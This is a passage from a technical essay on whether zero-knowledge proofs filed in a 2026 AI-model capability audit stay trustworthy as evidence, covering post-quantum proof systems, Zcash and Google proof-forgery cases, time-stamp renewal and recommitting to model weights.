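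An Ethereum Foundation guide to choosing a proof system lists no production deployment of lattice-based proofs and gives their size as undetermined. In late 2025, a16z crypto expected lattice-based systems to become attractive alternatives to hash-based ones within months or years, with substantially shorter proofs. Lattice-based proofs are too new to be the only proof on file for the chemistry audit in 2026.

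### Wrapping a hash-based proof in Groth16

Blockchains charge for every byte they store and every operation they perform, so a 200-kilobyte proof is expensive. Systems such as RISC Zero and SP1 can reduce the cost by running the hash-based proof's verifier inside a Groth16 circuit. The resulting Groth16 proof shows that the prover has a hash-based proof the verifier accepts. Only the Groth16 proof, about 200 bytes long, goes on the blockchain.

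A forger who has recovered the Groth16 setup secrets can forge the outer proof directly, without breaking the hash or having an inner proof. However secure the inner system is, it doesn't protect someone who checks only the wrapper. The Ethereum Foundation's guide therefore counts such hybrids as vulnerable to quantum computers. A court can infer little about an archived file from the label "STARK", the common name for a hash-based proof without a trusted setup, unless it also knows what the last step was.

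The developer can avoid the problem by filing the inner proof as well. But in some systems the wrapper also hides the secret input, and the inner proof may reveal values from inside the model, which could leak weights. In those systems, the developer has to produce a properly masked inner proof. If the prover normally deletes the inner proof after wrapping it, the developer has to do this at the time of the audit.

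An audit rarely needs the wrapper. Ten thousand hash-based proofs of 200 kilobytes each, one for every chemistry question, take up 2 gigabytes, which the regulator could store on a memory stick.

### What the replacements can prove

The Ethereum Foundation's guide gives typical proof sizes for applications that protect private data. Proofs about large neural networks are often bigger, whichever cryptographic assumption they rely on.

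| Type of proof | Typical size | Survives Shor's algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Groth16 | About 200 bytes | No |
| PLONK with KZG | About 400 bytes | No |
| PLONK with a discrete-logarithm commitment, no pairing | About 1 KB | No |
| STARK with FRI | 50–200 KB | Yes |
| Other hash-based SNARKs | 70–250 KB | Yes |

Among language-model provers, the elliptic-curve systems have handled larger models. zkLLMPoT handles 13 billion parameters, though its proofs are many megabytes even for much smaller models. zkLLM reports a proving time of 620 seconds for Llama-2-7B, longer than the 388 seconds in the later comparison. zkGPT reports a 101-kilobyte proof for GPT-2 in under 25 seconds, faster than Jolt Atlas.

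Lagrange's DeepProve commits to its polynomials with hashes. The company announced in August 2025 that it had used DeepProve to prove a complete run of GPT-2, a model about a hundred times smaller than the largest in *zkLLMPoT*. In Lagrange's own benchmarks, DeepProve was 54 times faster than ezkl on a network with 4 million parameters and 158 times faster on a small image classifier. Polyhedra reports that zkPyTorch takes about 150 seconds to prove each token from Llama-3-8B on one processor core. zkPyTorch uses the Expander prover, which supports several kinds of commitment, and its proofs resist Shor's algorithm only if the developer chooses a hash-based one.

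These figures come from different machines and tasks, and the companies measured their own products, but the results still suggest that hashing doesn't make proving slow. Ethereum's progress suggests the same. Kadianakis reports that the time to prove a block fell from 16 minutes to 16 seconds, and many of the systems in that field are hash-based. Memory is a more likely obstacle for large models. At a rate of 1/4, with 4 bytes per value, the encoded weights of a 13-billion-parameter model fill 208 gigabytes before the prover has calculated anything with them.

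The hash-based method that takes the least compute is the random-path protocol from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, which is not a SNARK. Its hashes would remain secure against a quantum computer, but its proofs reveal weights, so it can't replace a zero-knowledge proof in the chemistry audit.

Audit researchers know about the quantum threat but don't yet require post-quantum security. Scaramuzza and colleagues list it as one of five criteria for choosing a proof system, and their survey of tools includes Cairo with Stwo, a hash-based system from StarkWare. But they benchmarked only ezkl and a Groth16 tool, and Shor's algorithm breaks both.

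### Whether to switch now

The case for waiting is mostly about software. The Ethereum Foundation's guide notes that developers have to rebuild their circuits for a hash-based system and that pairing-based tools are more mature. a16z crypto argues that bugs will be a bigger danger than quantum computers for years to come. It also cites Rainbow and SIKE, two post-quantum schemes that researchers broke with ordinary computers late in NIST's selection process. A developer who rushes to a new prover in 2026 could have forgeable proofs within a year.

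Rainbow and SIKE relied on relatively new mathematical assumptions, though, and hash-based proofs don't need one if the developer uses SHA-256 and the proven settings for FRI. They also don't need a setup ceremony. Their main disadvantage is their size, which matters on a blockchain but hardly at all in a regulator's archive. If a model is small enough for a hash-based prover, its developer should probably start using one for any record that has to last ten years.

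For a larger model, the developer may have to file an elliptic-curve proof for now and keep the weights, salt and questions so that it can prove the same statement again later. It could also make a hash-based proof about a random sample of the questions. Using 500 of the 10,000 questions would raise the sampling error, at the same level of confidence, from 2 to about 9 percentage points, which is still small enough to distinguish a model that scores 30% from one that scores 90%. As with the full set, the auditor has to draw the sample after the developer commits.

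Where producing both kinds of proof is practical, filing both protects against a bug in the newer proof's software and a quantum attack on the older proof. The court should require both proofs to pass, so that a forger has to defeat both systems. The developer has to check the masking in each proof, because a leak in either would expose the weights.

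## Whether an old proof is still evidence once its assumption has failed

Suppose the developer filed only a pairing-based proof in 2026, and in 2034 somebody builds a quantum computer that can compute discrete logarithms. When the court reopens the file in 2036, anyone with access to such a machine can forge a proof that passes the same check. The 2026 proof may still be good evidence. a16z crypto argues that a SNARK made before a capable quantum computer existed stays trustworthy, even if it uses elliptic curves, because attackers could not find convincing proofs of false statements before then.

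The article applies the same reasoning to signatures, as archivists have done since the 2000s. According to a draft standard from the IETF, which sets technical standards for the internet, a digital signature keeps its value as evidence only if someone can prove that the signed data existed before the algorithm became weak. Babbush and colleagues at Google likewise consider the Groth16 proof in their paper sound because no machine that could forge it exists yet.

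### What the argument takes for granted

a16z crypto mentions only one condition, that the proof is older than the machine. The court would also have to believe that nobody had a capable machine in secret, that nobody had kept the setup secret, and that the proof system and its software worked as intended in 2026.

Anyone can type "2026" into a file, so the court needs outside evidence of the date. The usual evidence is a time-stamp. An authority makes one by adding the current time to the file's hash and signing both. If the authority signs with elliptic curves, a quantum computer that can forge the proof can also forge the time-stamp. The time-stamp should cover the statement, the verification key and the setup parameters along with the proof. Otherwise, the developer could later substitute a verification key whose setup secret it knows.

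A time-stamp shows that a file existed no later than a certain date. That is enough for the proof and the commitment, but the court also has to know that the auditor picked the questions after the developer committed. The auditor can show this by waiting for the commitment's time-stamp and then deriving the selection from a public random number published the next day, such as a lottery result. Nobody could have known the selection earlier, but a developer who had stolen the whole pool of questions could have prepared for all of them.

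The possibility of a secret quantum computer matters little for a proof made in 2026. The smallest design for the attack needs almost 10,000 qubits. Some known machines have more than 1,000, but a16z crypto points out that their qubits make too many errors and have too few connections for it. A secret project would therefore have had to be far ahead of everyone else. Secrecy is a greater concern for a proof made in 2032, because developers may be hiding their progress by then. The court would have to allow for a gap between the first capable machine and the first publicly known one. If it allowed three years and the public machine appeared in 2034, it would treat proofs made after 2031 with suspicion.

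A proof's date doesn't rule out forgery by someone who already had the setup secret *τ* in 2026. A ceremony with thousands of participants makes it very unlikely that anyone had *τ*, but if the developer ran the setup alone, the court has to take the developer's word that it didn't keep *τ*. Recovering *τ* with a quantum computer in 2034 doesn't help settle this, because it can't show who already knew the number in 2026.

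### Two flaws in Zcash

Zcash is a cryptocurrency that uses SNARKs to hide who pays whom and how much. Its first version, launched in 2016, followed a published setup procedure that mistakenly produced some public numbers that honest provers never need. Electric Coin Company (2019), the firm behind Zcash, explains that a cheater could use these numbers to get around a consistency check and turn a proof of one statement into a valid-looking proof of another.

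The files the company distributed to users didn't contain the extra numbers, but the transcript of the setup ceremony did, and the company had put it online. Anyone who downloaded the transcript could have created coins from nothing, even if every participant in the ceremony had destroyed their part of the setup secret.

Ariel Gabizon, a cryptographer at the company, noticed the mistake on 1 March 2018. Only four people knew about it while the company took the transcript offline, claimed to have deleted it by accident, and prepared an upgrade to Groth16. The upgrade took effect on 28 October 2018, and the company disclosed the flaw on 5 February 2019. Experts had studied the scheme for years, and one of them found a different mistake in 2015 but missed this one. The paper that introduced the scheme gave no security proof for it and relied mainly on its similarity to an earlier scheme.

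Electric Coin Company believes that nobody exploited the flaw, because few people had the skills to do so, few had downloaded the transcript, and it found no trace of an attack in the blockchain. It also watched the total in the affected pool of coins, because a total below zero would have revealed counterfeiting. But this check would have missed a counterfeiter who withdrew less than honest users still had in the pool. All of this evidence comes from outside the proofs, since a proof for a counterfeit coin looks just like a proof for a real one.

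Zcash's newer Orchard pool had another such flaw from May 2022 until early June 2026. Orchard's proof system, Halo2, has no setup secret. The mistake was in the circuit, which let a cheater use false inputs in an elliptic-curve multiplication and still pass the check. *The Orchard Counterfeiting Vulnerability* (Wilcox, McGee and Hornby, 2026) describes how Taylor Hornby found the mistake on 29 May with the help of Claude Opus 4.8, an AI model released the day before. He then made unlimited counterfeit coins on a private test network.

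Wilcox and colleagues think it unlikely that anyone exploited the flaw earlier, but accept that cryptography alone can't settle this. Schneier (2026), in *Critical Zcash Vulnerability Found and Fixed*, says there is no way of knowing. According to The Block's *Zcash activates Ironwood upgrade, launching new shielded pool after Orchard vulnerability*, a new pool opened in July 2026 and Orchard now allows only withdrawals. Zcash's rules limit those withdrawals to the amount that users legitimately put in, about 4.5 million coins, which protects the money supply whether or not anyone exploited the flaw. If counterfeit coins exist and their owner withdraws first, honest users who withdraw last will lose money.

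According to Bitcoinist's *Zcash Founder Says Ironwood Will Verify ZEC Supply On Day One*, Zcash founder Zooko Wilcox treats the soundness of the current supply as more important than whether anyone ever made counterfeit coins. That priority is reasonable for a currency, but the court in 2036 has to decide whether a particular proof from 2026 was genuine, and limiting withdrawals can't settle that.

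### A forgery of Google's proof

Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* describes how the security company forged a proof of a better result in April 2026, two weeks after Google announced its circuits for attacking elliptic curves. Google's proof shows that a program simulated the secret circuit on 9,024 test cases, checked the answers, and counted the gates and qubits.

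The circuit is a list of operations, each with a number from 0 to 17 that gives its type. Google's programmers had turned off the check that these numbers were valid, probably to make the proof faster to produce. The program used one table to decide which gate counter to increase and another to carry out the operation. Trail of Bits chose a number beyond the end of the first table, which made the program jump straight into the second. The program then carried out the Toffoli gate without counting it, so the counter stayed at zero.

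The program also allowed a Toffoli gate to use one qubit as both its inputs and its output, which resets the qubit to 0. Real quantum gates are reversible, so they can't erase information this way. With this shortcut, Trail of Bits could write an ordinary program for adding points on the curve and pass it off as a quantum circuit.

| | Google's low-gate circuit | Google's low-qubit circuit | Forged circuit |
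|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 17 million | 17 million | 8.3 million |
| Qubits | 1,425 | 1,175 | 1,164 |
| Toffoli gates, according to the proof | 2.1 million | 2.7 million | 0 |

The forged circuit actually performed almost six million Toffoli gates. Google's unpatched verifier accepts the forged proof under the original verification key, and no cryptographic test can distinguish it from an honest one. Trail of Bits didn't need to attack Groth16, the elliptic curve or the setup. It could have obtained a genuine time-stamp for its forgery in April 2026, years before a capable quantum computer will exist, by most forecasts.

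Google corrected the program, and Trail of Bits says the scientific claims are unaffected. The open circuits that other researchers published later in 2026 also support them. The chemistry audit may have no such independent confirmation. A developer who wrote the audit program could even leave in a bug like this on purpose, so the auditor should write the program or have someone else review it.

### How much doubt each kind of failure casts

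Suppose a judge initially considers the 30% claim as likely to be true as false. A developer can always produce a proof of a true claim, but can produce one for a false claim only if it is able to forge it, which has some probability *p*. After seeing the proof, the judge should believe the claim with probability 1/(1 + *p*). That is 99.99% if *p* is one in ten thousand, and 91% if *p* is one in ten. If *p* is 1, it is 50%, the same as before the judge saw the proof.

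The relevant value of *p* is the one for 2026, when the developer filed the proof. A quantum computer built in 2034 hardly changes that value, because a forger in 2026 would have needed hardware that was still eight years away. The same holds for a new quantum algorithm against hash functions or lattices, because even someone who knew it in 2026 would have had no computer to run it on.

A classical attack published in 2034 is more troubling, because anyone who already knew it could have used it in 2026. People sometimes keep such knowledge to themselves. The IBM team that designed DES, an American encryption standard from the 1970s, knew about differential cryptanalysis by 1974, but academic researchers didn't publish it until about 1990. How far *p* rises depends partly on how much computing the attack needs. If a new attack on BN254 took 2^80 steps, only someone with two weeks on a machine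 performing 10^18 operations a second could have used it. If it took 2^50 steps, a desktop computer could have done it in a day or two, and the court would have to consider many more suspects.

Software bugs usually take little computing to exploit, so the main question is whether the developer could have known about the bug. The Orchard flaw survived four years of expert review, which suggests few people could have found it before 2026. But Hornby found it within about a day of getting a new AI model, so a dishonest person with a similar model could have been just as fast. A court that learns of a bug in the 2026 audit software would therefore want to know which AI tools the developer had at the time. AI developers can often use their own models before anyone else.

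| What happens after 2026 | What a forger needed in 2026 | Effect on a proof reliably dated to 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone builds a capable quantum computer | A machine far more capable than any known one | Almost none |
| Someone publishes a classical attack | Knowledge of the attack and enough ordinary computers | Ranges from slight to severe, depending on how hard the attack was to find and run |
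| Someone finds a bug in the audit program | Knowledge of the bug | Often severe, especially if the developer wrote the program |

Some bugs leave the old proof usable. If the verifier's software skipped a check on the proof, the court can add the check and rerun the software on the same file. This doesn't work for the mistakes in Google's program or in Orchard, because the verification key belonged to the faulty program or circuit. A corrected version needs a new key and a new proof.

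### Why a proof without a date loses its value

Once forgers have the setup secrets, the court might receive one proof that the committed model scored at most 30% and another that it scored at least 90%. If both pass the check and neither has a reliable date, *p* is 1 for both and the court learns nothing from either. If only the 30% proof has a time-stamp from 2026, the court can ignore the other. Reliable dates therefore also protect an honest developer against a rival who forges incriminating proofs.

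Some proofs can't convince a court even while every assumption holds. Suppose the developer wants to show that it knows the exponent 20 in the public value *y* = *g*^20, and exponents again wrap around at 101. It picks 5 at random and sends *g*^5. The auditor replies with a random challenge, 3, and the developer answers 5 + 3 × 20 = 65. The auditor checks that *g*^65 equals *g*^5 · *y*^3. Someone who didn't know the 20 could have prepared for at most one of the 101 possible challenges, so the auditor is almost sure that the developer knows it.

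The auditor's notes of this conversation prove nothing to anyone else. Without knowing the exponent, the auditor could have chosen the challenge 3 and the answer 40 first, then calculated an opening message that passes the check with them, *g*^40 divided by *y*^3. The developer convinced the auditor only because the opening message came before the challenge, and the notes don't prove that order.

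The Fiat–Shamir transform solves this problem by deriving the challenge from a hash of the opening message. Scaramuzza and colleagues describe the result as a self-contained proof that any verifier can check independently. Cryptographers call such evidence transferable. An auditor running an interactive test can make its record transferable in a similar way, by getting the opening message time-stamped and taking the challenge from a public random number published afterwards.

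A developer may prefer evidence that would convince only the auditor, even if it leaked. Markus Jakobsson, Kazue Sako and Russell Impagliazzo proposed designated-verifier proofs for this purpose in 1996. The developer proves that either its claim is true or it knows the auditor's secret key. The auditor knows it hasn't shared the key, so it believes the claim. Everyone else has to consider that the auditor could have used the key to make the proof itself. A leaked copy would be useless to a competitor, but also to the court in 2036, which could only call the auditor as a witness.

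### Time-stamps and their renewal

The regulator can protect the date from quantum computers by using an authority that signs with a hash-based signature. In the simplest version, the signer creates two random strings for each bit it may sign and publishes their hashes. It later reveals one string to sign a 0 or the other to sign a 1. A forger would have to find an input that hashes to a published value, which is infeasible even with Grover's algorithm.

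Practical versions take 7 to 8 kilobytes per signature, according to a16z crypto, compared with 64 bytes for an elliptic-curve signature. a16z crypto recommends them now for uses such as software updates, alongside an ordinary signature in case the new software has bugs. An archive can easily store the extra bytes. With a Merkle tree, one signature can also cover all 10,000 proofs in the chemistry audit. Each proof then needs only 14 extra hashes, or 448 bytes, to show that it belongs to the tree.

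A hash-based signature doesn't stop the authority from lying about the time, and someone who steals its key in 2035 can sign a time-stamp dated 2026. The regulator can guard against this by using two independent authorities or by printing the root of the tree in a newspaper. Old newspapers are hard to change, and their dates don't depend on cryptography.

If the file already has an ordinary elliptic-curve time-stamp, the regulator can renew it. The IETF's *Evidence Record Syntax (ERS)*, a 2007 standard (RFC 4998), sets out the procedure. Before the old method fails, an archive obtains a new time-stamp that covers the original data and all its earlier time-stamps. Suppose the regulator renews a 2026 time-stamp in 2031, using a hash-based signature. In 2036 anyone with a quantum computer can forge an elliptic-curve time-stamp dated 2026, but the renewal shows that the one in the file already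 existed in 2031. If nobody could forge such time-stamps in 2031, that time-stamp and its date are genuine.

Brandner and Hunter (2004), in an early draft of the standard, distinguish two kinds of renewal. If only the signature is getting weak, the archive can hash the old time-stamp and have an authority sign the result. If the hash function is getting weak, the archive also has to hash the original files again with a new function. Otherwise, someone who had prepared two files with the same old hash could later swap one for the other, and the new time-stamp would be valid for both.

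The regulator can do all this without the developer's help, because it doesn't need the weights. But renewal only works if the regulator does it before anyone can forge the time-stamp. If a government secretly had a capable quantum computer in 2030, a renewal in 2031 would only show that the time-stamp existed in 2031, and the government could have forged it by then. Renewal also can't repair a proof that was false from the start, such as Trail of Bits' forgery. It would only preserve the forgery's date.

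### Keeping the model and proving the claim again

The best response to a classical attack or a software bug is to check the original claim again. If the developer has kept the audited weights, the salt and the questions, a court-appointed expert can open the commitment and rerun the test. For a model with 13 billion parameters, running all 10,000 questions at 512 tokens each takes about 1.3 × 10^17 operations, which one modern graphics processor can do in less than an hour. The expert should run the rounded version of the model that the proof was about, because it calculates with whole numbers and so gives exactly the same answers on a computer from 2036 as on one from 2026.

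A developer who doesn't want to show the weights to an expert can instead prove the same statement again with a newer system. Google did something similar. Its paper of 17 April 2026 gives a different verification key from the one in Trail of Bits' forgery. It also lists new hashes for the circuits, because Google now hashes the circuit files directly. Google says the circuits are unchanged, and readers who want to check the old hashes need the earlier version of the software. An audit archive should also keep the old software and the original commitment. If the commitment changes, the developer has to prove that the old and new ones contain the same weights.

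How long the developer can wait to replace the proof depends on the type of commitment. If it is a salted hash, the developer can replace the proof even after quantum computers have made the old one forgeable, because the hash still identifies the audited weights. A Pedersen commitment requires a new proof before quantum computers can break it, because afterwards a developer with a quantum computer could open the old commitment to a harmless model and truthfully prove that this model scored at most 30%.

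A developer that uses an elliptic-curve commitment in 2026 should therefore file a salted hash of the same weights at the same time and show that the two match. Otherwise, a dishonest developer could commit to a dangerous model with the Pedersen scheme and hash a harmless one. In 2036, it could open both to the harmless model, and the court would see nothing wrong. A developer can prove the match in zero knowledge, but hashing all the weights inside a proof takes an enormous amount of computing. Alternatively, it can show both openings in 2026 to a trusted expert, who signs a statement that they agree.

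Logs help answer questions the cryptography leaves open, such as who wrote the audit program, which version the developer ran, and when the auditor sent the questions. Each party should send the other a hash of its logs during the audit and get it time-stamped, so that neither can rewrite its account later.

All these checks require the developer to have kept its files and to cooperate. A company with something to hide may say that it has lost the salt. The regulator can discourage this with a rule, agreed in 2026, that a developer who can't open the commitment or produce a new proof when asked can no longer rely on the old proof. The rule would be harsh on an honest company that lost its files in a fire, so the regulator might let developers store a sealed copy with a third party.

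### The audit file in 2036

Suppose the developer used a salted hash, the setup had thousands of participants, and the regulator obtained a hash-based time-stamp in 2026. If the only later event is the arrival of a quantum computer in 2034, the court can accept the old Groth16 proof without the developer's involvement and with almost the same confidence as on the day it was filed.

Suppose a researcher finds a bug in the audit program in 2035. The time-stamp still shows when the developer filed the proof, but the court no longer knows whether the developer forged it. The court should order a new proof under a different system, or have an expert run the questions on the committed weights. If the weights score 28%, the developer's claim was true despite the bug. If they score 90%, the developer filed a false proof in 2026, and the court can use the hash from that filing to identify the dangerous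 model.

If the developer no longer has the weights, the court is in the same position as the users of Zcash. It can ask how hard the bug was to find, whether the developer had the tools to find it, and whether the model's public behaviour fitted a score of 30%. The answers might be enough for a civil case, where the court only has to decide which account is more likely, but they would be weak support for a criminal conviction.

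### Why the same repairs can't restore secrecy

Time-stamps and renewals work because a later attack can't change what existed in 2026. They can't protect encrypted weights that an eavesdropper copied that year, because nothing the developer does to its own files changes the copy. A time-stamp on the ciphertext would only help the eavesdropper, because a buyer could use it to confirm that the stolen model was the audited one.

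A new proof can't hide what an old proof revealed. If the developer's tool left out the random masks in 2026, everyone who downloaded the proof still has the exposed values, and replacing the file in the regulator's archive doesn't change that. In both Zcash cases, by contrast, the flaw let people forge proofs but didn't expose users' private data, so replacing the proof system was a useful repair.

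Some of the repairs put the weights at greater risk. A developer that has to open its commitment in 2036 must store the weights and the salt for ten years, and every backup could be stolen. Each expert who runs the questions needs access to the model, and each new proof could leak information about the weights if the developer forgets a mask. The developer can limit the danger by keeping the archived weights offline and encrypting them with a 256-bit key that it never sends over a network.
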